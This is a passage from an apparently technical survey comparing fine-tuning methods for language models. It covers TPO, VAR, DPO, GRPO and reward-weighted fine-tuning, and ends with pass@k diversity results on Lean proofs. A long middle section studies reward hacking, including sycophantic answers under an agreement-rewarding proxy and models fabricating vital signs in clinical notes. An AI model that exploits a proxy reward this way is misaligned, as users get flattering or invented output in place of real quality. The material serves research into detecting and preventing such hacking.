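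Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Some loss is unavoidable when the target moves answers away from the model's stronger languages. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher.

Kulkarni and colleagues do not explain why reverse KL overtook forward KL when correctness was also rewarded. The rewards also differ in scale, which complicates the comparison. For a category that has a target share of 0.2 and appears once in a group of 16, the reward is 0.14 under squared error, 0.37 under Jensen–Shannon, 1.16 under reverse KL and 2.2 under forward KL. With the same nominal weight on correctness, forward KL's distributional signal is therefore about 16 times as strong as that of squared error. This may partly explain why squared error had a poorer fit but higher accuracy than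 the others on the three-language targets. The weight on correctness also affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence did.

In some runs, a required category fell to less than 2 per cent of the answers. If all 16 answers in a group belong to one category, they receive the same distributional reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. The reward then does nothing to restore the missing category until the model happens to sample it. CGM had the same difficulty with very rare peaks.

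### Tasks with one correct answer

Target Policy Optimization (TPO) fits the model to a tilted target within each group of samples. Kaddour tested it mostly on tasks with one correct output per prompt, where the error is the share of attempts that miss that output or, in some tasks, the share of wrong tokens. These tests measure how well a method finds the correct output, but not how far the model is from a tilt of a fixed base model. TPO's target moves with the current model, and in the controlled tasks every model starts from scratch.

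The simplest task was to choose the one correct action out of 100. TPO kept improving after its error fell below 1 per cent, while GRPO and the basic policy gradient levelled off at higher errors. DG, a 2026 policy-gradient method that gives more weight to surprising successes, did about as well as TPO. In another test, a small network classified handwritten digits but was trained using only whether each guess was right. TPO's final error was 2.9 per cent, compared with 5.3 for the basic policy gradient and 5.9 for GRPO. When Kaddour kept TPO's scores but used them as ordinary policy-gradient weights, the error was 7.2 per cent.

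In the sequence tasks, a two-layer transformer had to perform operations such as reversing a string of tokens. When each token earned its own reward and there were 16 possible tokens, TPO reached 1 per cent error in 102 steps, GRPO in 148, PPO in 259 and DG in 393. The gap was wider when the model was rewarded only at the end, and only if the whole sequence was correct. With two possible tokens and a length of 10, a random guess succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so at first fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake after training.

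| Method | Length 7, equal prompts | Length 10, equal prompts | Length 7, equal samples | Length 10, equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 19.0 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 50.4 | 9.6 | 48.7 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | over 95 | 78.1 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | over 95 | 38.6 | over 95 |
| DG | 33.8 | over 95 | 47.7 | over 95 |

In the comparison with equal numbers of prompts, TPO and GRPO draw eight outputs per prompt, while PPO and DG draw one. In the comparison with equal numbers of samples, PPO and DG get eight times as many prompts. This change should not affect TPO or GRPO, yet TPO's error at length 10 was 7.4 per cent in one comparison and 19.0 per cent in the other. That suggests large variation between runs or an undescribed difference in the set-up. TPO's lead over GRPO, about 30 to 43 points, is larger than this discrepancy.

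Kaddour then removed parts of TPO. At length 10, removing the old model's probabilities from the target raised the error from 7.4 to over 99 per cent, as did replacing the fit to the target with policy-gradient weights. The old probabilities matter because most early groups contain only failures. For such a group, a target that includes the old probabilities equals the current model, so the first update is zero. If they are removed, the target is uniform over the group, and training makes the wrong outputs equally likely.

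Groups in which every sample fails still help when training takes several steps on the same batch. After successful groups have changed the model, the failed groups move it back toward its earlier probabilities. Removing groups whose samples all received equal rewards from GRPO's training raised its error from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent on sequences of length 8.

Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 samples per prompt also reduced the error, from 8.9 to 0.36 per cent for TPO and from 19.4 to 5.6 per cent for GRPO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of finding more successes, because standardising the rewards also makes the tilt stronger in larger groups. When only one sample in a group succeeds, the tilt multiplies its odds against a failure by about 21 in a group of 8 and by about 3,200 in a group of 64.

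TPO's most consistent advantage in these tests was that it worked without careful tuning. GRPO's disadvantage depended partly on its settings. With 32 samples per prompt, GRPO's error was 37.6 per cent with two passes over each batch, 6.3 per cent with four and 1.1 per cent with sixteen, while TPO's stayed below 2.3 per cent throughout this range. TPO was also fairly insensitive to the temperature of its target. On a reversal task, it reached 1 per cent error within 141 steps at every setting from 0.25 to 2.

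TPO's advantage partly carried over to language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both methods finished at about 85 to 87 per cent. On graph-colouring puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B, TPO scored about 0.96, while GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, TPO scored 0.96 and GRPO scored 0.81. The puzzle scores come from the training problems, so they measure how well each method optimised the reward, not how well the models would solve new puzzles.

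## Comparisons on learned rewards, and reward hacking

The goal in the previous section's experiments was correct by definition. Rewards for qualities such as helpfulness usually come from a trained network or a judge, a language model prompted to grade answers. Such a score is only a proxy for the quality it should measure (the true reward), so a model's score can rise while its answers get worse.

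### VAR against DPO and GRPO

Du and colleagues compared DPO with VAR, which weights each training answer by exp(r/β) divided by an estimate of the partition function. They fine-tuned four Llama models (1 to 13 billion parameters) and six Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 32 billion) on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to counter known faults of reward models, such as favouring long answers. A reward model trained on the same dataset supplied VAR's weights and also scored the finished models on 8,200 test conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average scores for six of the ten models, where SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

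| Model | Before | DPO | VAR | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 25.9 | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.0 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (4-bit) | 37.3 | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

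When training began from the pretrained model, VAR scored higher than DPO for all ten models, and its average lead was 7.0 points. When supervised fine-tuning came first, VAR scored higher for nine of the ten, and its average lead was 5.7 points. DPO left the 32-billion-parameter model, which Du and colleagues trained in 4-bit precision to save memory, below its starting score, which suggests a failed run. Without that model, the average leads shrink to 6.2 and 3.9 points.

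The reward tables don't include supervised fine-tuning alone. VAR is weighted supervised fine-tuning, so without that baseline the tables don't show how much the weighting contributed.

Both methods used the same learning rates, 1e-5 and 5e-6, but the comparison may not have been fair, because a rate that suits a weighted supervised loss may be too high for DPO. DPO's validation reward was volatile and tended to fall from the early steps, as one would expect if the rate were too high. Du and colleagues report neither β nor the KL divergence from the starting model. A method can score higher simply by moving further from the base model, so the tables can't show which method gets more reward for the same KL.

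In a second evaluation, which didn't depend on the reward model, GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data, using 99 conversations from each of four subsets. For Llama models that were already instruction-tuned, VAR's win rate was 62 per cent against DPO's 29 at 1 billion parameters, 74 against 66 at 3 billion, and 71 against 49 at 8 billion. DPO had the higher win rate on harmlessness at 3 billion parameters, 76 per cent to 63.

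One example shows why a separate judge was useful. The prompt was about finding out how much gas a car can hold. The VAR model's two-sentence answer, which recommended checking the owner's manual or asking the manufacturer, scored 31.7. The DPO model's answer digressed into storage limits for liquefied gas and scored 60.8, so the reward model still favoured length despite its special training data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama after supervised fine-tuning, DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's. The length bias should therefore have helped DPO, which makes VAR's lead more credible, but it also makes the score a poor measure of quality.

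VAR was compared with only one reinforcement learning method, GRPO, and not with PPO. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and took 174 minutes per epoch, while VAR scored 67.3 and took 42 minutes. On Llama3.2-3B, GRPO needed supervised fine-tuning first to train stably, then scored 60.3 and took 188 minutes. VAR started from the pretrained model, scored 61.5 and took 37 minutes. GRPO was probably poorly tuned on Llama, since DPO scored 69.0 on the same model after supervised fine-tuning.

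The speed advantage is easier to believe, since GRPO has to generate new answers during training while VAR reuses existing ones. VAR took somewhat longer than DPO (32 minutes) or plain supervised fine-tuning (28 minutes) on the same four A100 processors. Its preprocessing adds work because estimating Z(x) from each batch requires the reward model to score every prompt in a batch of eight with every answer in the batch.

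VAR's effect on general benchmarks depended on the task. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored answers per prompt. They gave VAR only the best answer to each prompt. The average over four benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 68.4 with VAR and fell to 57.4 with DPO. Most of VAR's gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 29.3 to 61.4 per cent. On grade-school mathematics, VAR lowered accuracy from 86.1 to 74.3 per cent, about as much as DPO did.

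### Reward-weighted fine-tuning for conversations

Training on stored data is especially attractive for conversations, because online reinforcement learning must generate full multi-turn exchanges at every update. This observation motivates *DRIFT*, a 2026 method based on importance-weighted fine-tuning. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) generate the conversations once and weight the supervised loss by each conversation's reward. The figures below are from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*.

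Mukherjee and colleagues tested two weightings. ReFit uses the reward itself, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and is justified by the lower bound u ≥ 1 + log u, which also justifies filtered fine-tuning. SWiFt standardises the rewards of the conversations sampled for the same task, which makes some weights negative. Its loss therefore has no lower limit, and training has to stop early. They trained for one pass over the data.

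The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the data came from six question-answering, database and mathematics datasets with 500 tasks each. A simulated user posed the problem, encouraged the model to think more deeply and then asked for a final answer. The base model attempted each task three times, and GPT-4o scored the conversations. Every trained method used these stored conversations. STaR-GATE fine-tunes on the highest-scoring ones with equal weights, and StepDPO applies DPO to individual turns. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct when the prompt asked for reasoning. Standard errors for the trained methods are about 2 to 5 percentage points.

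| Dataset | Base | STaR-GATE | DPO | StepDPO | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 27.7 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA | 49.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| CoSQL | 20.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

On the sixth dataset, MathDial, every method was correct less than 20 per cent of the time. SWiFt had the best accuracy in 7 of the 12 settings (six datasets, each with and without the request for reasoning).

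The improvement over equal weighting is larger than the noise on ARC, MMLU and SciQA, but not on OpenBookQA and CoSQL. The improvement over the base model probably comes more from format than from knowledge. GPT-4o rated the base model's ARC answers 7.3 out of 10 for correctness, although only 38 per cent of the base model's final answers matched the key. That would happen if the base model's reasoning was often correct but its final choice wasn't in the expected form.

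The judge's score also diverged from accuracy. On CoSQL, SWiFt raised accuracy from 20 to 65 per cent while the overall score it was training on fell from 5.65 to 4.87. That score also fell on MMLU and MathDial. A falling reward alongside rising accuracy is the reverse of reward hacking, and it means that optimising the judge's score can't fully explain the gains in accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran neither PPO nor GRPO, partly because, they argue, both need rewards for individual tokens. GRPO doesn't, because it can give every token in an answer the same reward. The paper reports similar training times for all the methods it ran, but no KL divergences. Like VAR's results, these results support reward-weighted likelihood as a low-compute competitor to DPO, but don't establish how it compares with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

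### Why a perfect fit can still be hacked

Reward-weighted likelihood, DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning can all have the same tilted distribution as their target, and if the proxy reward is wrong, that target is wrong whichever method is used. Switching to a supervised loss therefore does not by itself prevent reward hacking, though reward hacking is often treated as a fault of reinforcement learning.

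Let r(y) be the proxy reward, t(y) the true reward, and λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a stronger tilt. For one prompt, the mean true reward under the tilt is

T(λ) = Σ t(y)·π0(y)·exp(λ·r(y)) / Z(λ)

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of r(y), and differentiating 1/Z(λ) subtracts Z'(λ)/Z(λ), which is the mean proxy reward. Writing E_λ for an average over the tilt gives

T'(λ) = E_λ[t·r] − E_λ[t]·E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(t, r)

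The mean true reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. Replacing t by r shows that the mean proxy reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. Strengthening the tilt raises the mean proxy reward unless all outputs have the same proxy reward, but it raises the mean true reward only while the two rewards are positively correlated across the tilted model's outputs.

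In the three-output example, A, B and C have base probabilities 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3. Suppose their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the proxy reward is correct for A and B but far too high for C.

| λ | Mean proxy reward | KL from base model | Covariance | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.19 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
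| 3 | 2.84 | 4.04 | −0.13 | 0.07 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.49 when λ is 1.18. As λ increases further, probability shifts from B to C. A model that exactly matches the λ = 3 target has zero KL divergence to it but is much worse than the base model.

A good correlation between reward and quality on base-model samples guarantees only that the first small step helps, because it reflects their covariance only at λ = 0. With many prompts, the covariance that matters is the one within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model that gives high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones could correlate well with quality overall without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

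Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, demonstrated reward hacking without training a model. They gave Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer, and allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's. The proxy was the same model prompted to reward agreement with the user. With only two outputs, they could compute the tilt exactly. At λ = 4, the error rate rose from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The whole increase came from the target, because they used neither a reinforcement-learning algorithm nor an imperfect optimiser.

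A poor fit, however, can hide a bad target. At λ = 2, with weights normalised within groups of eight, the bias described earlier makes the model answer C only 7 per cent of the time instead of 58 per cent. It answers B about 65 per cent of the time, so its mean true reward is about 0.65, twice that of the target. Weighted training on stored answers may therefore look resistant to hacking because the data contain few of the outputs that the proxy overrates. This protection would disappear with larger groups, or with fresh samples from a model that had already moved toward C.

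### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the classic measurements. They trained small proxy reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model increased. They fitted the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of that divergence. The fit was d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

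The covariance formula accounts for the early part of the best-of-n curve. The weak-tilt approximation from the theory section, applied to the true reward, gives

gain ≈ corr(t, r)·sd(t)·√(2·KL)

where the correlation and the standard deviation are those under the base model. A better proxy starts with a steeper slope, but the formula gives no information about where the curve turns.

In 2024, Rafailov and co-authors studied DPO and two related losses, which use neither a reinforcement-learning loop nor a separate reward model that could be exploited. They still found over-optimisation, with the same rise and fall, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

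Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) later examined how the decline happens under DPO in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. They found that DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers mainly by making the rejected ones less likely. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, Mistral-7B's average answer length grew from 790 after supervised fine-tuning to 1,347 after DPO. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, also rose from 2.5 to 9.7 per cent, so the extra length was not all padding. Their remedy, which keeps the angles between a layer's weight vectors fixed during training, reached a win rate of 11.4 per cent with an average length of 1,042.

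They explain the suppression by noting that a preferred answer's log-probability can't exceed 0, whereas a rejected answer's can fall without limit. That ceiling hardly matters for long texts, because an answer with a log-probability of −200 could become e^100 times as likely and still be at −100. A more plausible reason is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't control which of them moves. If so, part of DPO's decline comes from how training moves the model toward the target, in addition to any error in the preferences.

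Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that the curve must have this shape. They replace each proxy reward with its percentile among base-model answers, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and consider methods with one setting θ that shifts probability toward higher percentiles. Best-of-n, with θ = n, and the exponential tilt are two such methods. They conclude that the mean true reward has at most one turning point as θ grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

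The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the top 10 per cent by proxy reward, except those between the top 0.1 and the top 0.001 per cent, and 0 for all other answers. The mean true reward of best-of-n is then 0.10 for n = 1, 0.91 for n = 100, 0.10 for n = 10,000 and nearly 1 for n = 1,000,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-n and the tilt, the mean true reward does have a single peak if the average true reward at each percentile of proxy reward rises and then falls only once. This extra assumption about the reward is reasonable for many proxies.

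The practical part of the paper doesn't depend on the theorem. Soft best-of-n picks among n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(λ·r). Khalaf and colleagues show that for this method, as for the tilt, the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile is zero where true reward peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that point using a set of answers scored with both rewards.

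The first test of HedgeTune used 60,000 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a synthetic proxy that was wrong only for the highest-scoring answers. The algorithm found the peak in true reward for best-of-n. When the proxy was wrong for the top 5 per cent of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 upward. A second experiment used a published reward model as the true reward and much smaller Pythia models as proxies. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some proxies, true reward rose and then fell as usual, and an ordinary search over settings found the peak. Others disagreed with the true reward from the beginning, and for these the best choice was λ = 0.

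### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to limit reward hacking by discouraging unusual outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its success depends on how often the base model's outputs have extremely high rewards. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx)·P(r > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Suppose P(r > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. Moving a total probability of 10^−5 onto outputs with rewards above a million raises the mean reward by at least 10. Those outputs have a base probability of 10^−12, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is about 10^−5·log(10^7), less than 0.0002. If the tail were e^(−x) instead, the same change would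 produce a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can have arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. If the extreme rewards are errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a model's true quality is no better than the base model's in the limit. The tilted distribution also does not exist for a heavy-tailed reward, because its partition function, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β.

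The result for light tails is more encouraging. Suppose the proxy is t + e, where the error e is independent of the true reward t under the base model. The factor exp(λ·(t + e)) splits into exp(λ·t)·exp(λ·e), so t and e remain independent under the tilt, and

Cov_λ(t, t + e) = Var_λ(t) ≥ 0

A stronger tilt then never lowers the mean true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this mean grows without limit as β goes to zero if the true reward is unbounded and both parts are light-tailed. This guarantee does not apply to the three-output example because its only error is on an output with a true reward of 0.

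Filtering has the same weakness. Filtered fine-tuning on a learned score conditions the base model on a proxy reward above some threshold, a case they also consider. If the proxy's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, very high scores come from very large errors, so the mean true reward of the accepted outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

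Real reward models looked light-tailed in their tests. They tested two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 random token sequences, and also tested the larger one on 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were roughly normally distributed except for the larger model on random tokens, where the plots were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial inputs and found text with a higher reward, but Llama assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340. Producing that text 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

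These results limit the heavy-tail theorem more than they refute it. A finite set of outputs has a highest reward, so no real language model exactly meets the definition of a heavy tail, and capping the reward removes the problem. The theorem also shows that bad models with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. The shakier assumption behind the encouraging result is that the reward's error is independent of the answer's quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. Length bias is an obvious case, because the error depends on the answer's length, which also affects its quality.

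### Choosing where to collect true labels

If the target is at fault, one remedy is to correct the proxy before tilting. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs experts should label when they can label only a small number. Labelling base-model outputs is inefficient. In the three-output example, five draws from the base model have a 95 per cent chance of missing C, the only output with a wrong score, compared with about 1 per cent for five draws from the λ = 2 tilt.

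Let r now be the corrected proxy and t the true reward, and write π_f for the base model tilted by exp(λ·f). Training on r produces π_r when training on t would have produced π_t. By the identity from the theory section, the resulting loss in the KL-regularised objective is KL(π_r||π_t)/λ. That divergence is at most λ²/2 times the largest variance of t − r under any tilt between the two. If the labels come from a distribution ρ, each of those variances is at most Var_ρ(t − r) times the largest ratio of that tilt's probabilities to ρ's. Altogether,

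loss ≤ (λ/2) · (largest ratio) · Var_ρ(t − r)

The last factor is the remaining error on the kind of output that the experts saw. The ratio measures how badly ρ neglects outputs that the trained model might produce. Since nobody knows the true reward in advance, Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward f in a set around the original proxy j and choose ρ to make the worst ratio as small as possible. The answer, from a theorem by Shtarkov, is the envelope distribution:

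ρ*(y) ∝ the largest value of π_f(y) over all f in the set

It gives an output a high chance of review if any plausible reward would make that output common after training.

The set contains rewards that differ from j by a function with standard deviation at most M under π_j and total range at most S. An output with probability s under π_j then has the unnormalised envelope probability

s / (s + (1 − s)·exp(−λ·σ(s))), where σ(s) is the smaller of M/√(s(1 − s)) and S

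This formula needs only the model already tilted by the original proxy, and rejection sampling from that model gives draws from the envelope. But for long texts, s is tiny for every output. Unless λ·S is about as large as the texts' negative log-probabilities, the envelope multiplies every output's probability by nearly the same factor and is almost the same as π_j. Most of the benefit would then come from labelling outputs of the hacked model, and the reweighting would matter mainly when that model gives some bad outputs much higher probability than others.

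In the trivia experiment, correcting the proxy meant replacing it with the true reward on every labelled answer. The tilt's error rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 draws from the base model, but it was 2.1 per cent after 256 draws from the envelope, lower than the 3.1 per cent before tilting. Labelling both answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

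A second experiment used Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. The proxy was an 8-billion-parameter model that graded notes on completeness, so it rewarded notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, then GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the proxy's instructions. The table shows results after 128 updates of DPO with the corrected proxy, averaged over three runs.

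| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Only 1.6 per cent of the base model's notes contain this many fabrications, so a sample of eight has an 88 per cent chance of including no such note, and there was little reason for the rewritten instructions to forbid fabrications. The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Compared with no training, the envelope avoided harm more than it improved the notes. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied both the labels and the final quality scores, so the experiment can't detect errors in Terra's judgement.

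The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie in the chosen set around the original proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that one typically can't verify this. A serious error that the hacked model doesn't exploit would still be hard to find.

### Calibrated reward ensembles

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, leave the individual scores alone and change how the target combines them. Their simplest target is

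π0(y|x)^a · exp(λ·r(x,y)), renormalised

The exponent a tempers the base model. A value above 1 sharpens the model's preferences, and a value of 0 removes their influence. With several models or rewards, each gets its own weight in the exponent. The acronym in the title stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, where a logarithmic opinion pool is a weighted product of distributions. The weights can be negative, so a proxy that is usually wrong can count as evidence against the answers it favours.

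Wang and colleagues choose the weights by gradient ascent on the true reward of a small calibration set. At inference, they sample candidates from one model and pick among them using the weighted scores, without fine-tuning. The same target distribution could also be used for training.

The method works best when the models make different mistakes. The analysis uses questions with two answers and treats each model's evidence for the correct one as normally distributed. If each model alone is right 84 per cent of the time, four models with independent errors are right 97.7 per cent of the time together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 89.7 per cent, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92.1 per cent. Combining several reward models trained on the same preference data may therefore add little protection against reward hacking.

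The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, with 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. It paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose sampled answers were right 63.4 per cent of the time, with artificial proxies of varying accuracy. The calibrated combination was generally more accurate than either the model or the proxy alone. When the weight λ could not be negative, the combination's accuracy fell back toward the model's own as the proxy got worse. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy again once the proxy was right less than 40 per cent of the time, about the rate of random guessing on these questions.

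The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidate solutions per problem, and the average log-probabilities under all four models determined which solution was chosen.

| Model writing the candidates | Single sample | Best uncalibrated selection | Calibrated, sampled | Calibrated, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
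| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Calibration improved on the best simple selection rule by at most 3.4 points, and it gave no improvement when the strongest model wrote the candidates. Much of the gain for the weaker models came from having Phi-3.5-mini choose among their solutions, but a single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any of those combinations. This experiment tests model combination more than reward hacking, because it did not heavily optimise any flawed reward.

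The calibration set consists of candidates from the unmodified model, so it can miss rare outputs that the target distribution favors. Envelope sampling tries to close this gap. In the three-output example, a batch of 50 base-model draws often contains no C. The proxy looks perfect on such a batch because B has both the higher proxy reward and the higher true reward. Calibration would then keep increasing λ until it reached a limit on the weights, and a model trained toward the resulting target would mostly answer C. Selecting from a few candidates is less dangerous, because C can be selected only when it is among them. Calibrating over many prompts also helps if the same kind of error recurs often enough to appear in the set.

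## Measurements of diversity on tasks with checkable answers

When a program can check every answer, errors in the reward matter much less than they do with learned rewards, and the main concern is lost diversity. A model can become more accurate on its first attempt but no longer find solutions that the base model would have found within a hundred attempts. This loss matters in tasks such as theorem proving, where one valid proof among many failures is enough.

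### Pass@k, entropy and distinct solutions

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single sampled answer, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

and average over problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

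Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90 per cent on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45. But with 16 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model cannot score above 0.5.

Pass@k depends only on success rates, so it does not measure variety among correct answers. A model that has memorised one proof per theorem gets a perfect score at every k. For large k, guessing can also raise pass@k when answers are short. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the correct answer about 23 per cent of the time. When k equals n, the number of attempts sampled per problem, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, which makes the score noisy. With 256 attempts, a problem with a success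 rate of 1 in 256 has a 63 per cent chance of counting as solved.

Entropy measures how spread out the outputs are, whether or not they are correct or differ in substance. If a proof has ten places where two phrasings are equally likely, wording alone adds 10·log 2 ≈ 6.9 to the entropy. Wrong answers also tend to be more varied than right ones, so entropy can fall just because accuracy rises.

Counting distinct solutions comes closest to what people usually mean by diversity, but it needs a rule for when two solutions are the same. If the rule is an exact text match, every rewording counts as a new solution. A language model can group solutions by strategy instead, but different models may group them differently. The count also grows with the number of samples, so counts are comparable only at the same sample size.

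### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. α-DPG fits the filtered model using divergences that run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. The base model was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. They held out 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Each method trained for 200 steps with 512 proofs per step, and each finished model made 256 attempts at every test problem.

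The table gives pass rates in per cent. Premise entropy measures the variety of lemmas and earlier theorems that the generated proofs use. The rarity bonus gives extra credit to proofs that have low probability under the model. Pass@k training optimises pass@k directly, and GPG is another policy-gradient method.

| Method | KL coefficient | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
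| Base model | – | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GPG | 0 | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| GRPO, strong penalty | 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, rarity bonus | 0.001 | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 0.001 | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | – | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | – | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | – | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.995 | – | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |
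| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | – | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

GRPO had much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. Coverage was highest at α = 0.25, and values of α near 1 matched the reinforcement-learning methods on pass@1. Values in between trade coverage against pass@1.

Each test problem is worth half a percentage point, so some of these differences amount to only a few problems. Within 256 attempts, GRPO solved 162 problems, 11 fewer than the base model, so it failed on at least 11 that the base model solved. The α = 0.25 model solved 177, four more than the base model. Kruszewski and colleagues report that it failed on only three problems that the base model solved, which implies that it solved seven that the base model did not. A split of seven to three could easily be due to chance, but the α = 0.25 model's lead of 15 problems over GRPO is stronger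 evidence of a real difference.

They also sorted problems by success rate into easy (at least 80 per cent), medium and hard (below 20 per cent). GRPO and α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, but made others unsolvable, meaning that none of 256 attempts produced a valid proof. Some of these problems may still have a small success rate. GRPO with a strong KL penalty behaved like α = 0.25, with smaller improvements and few losses.

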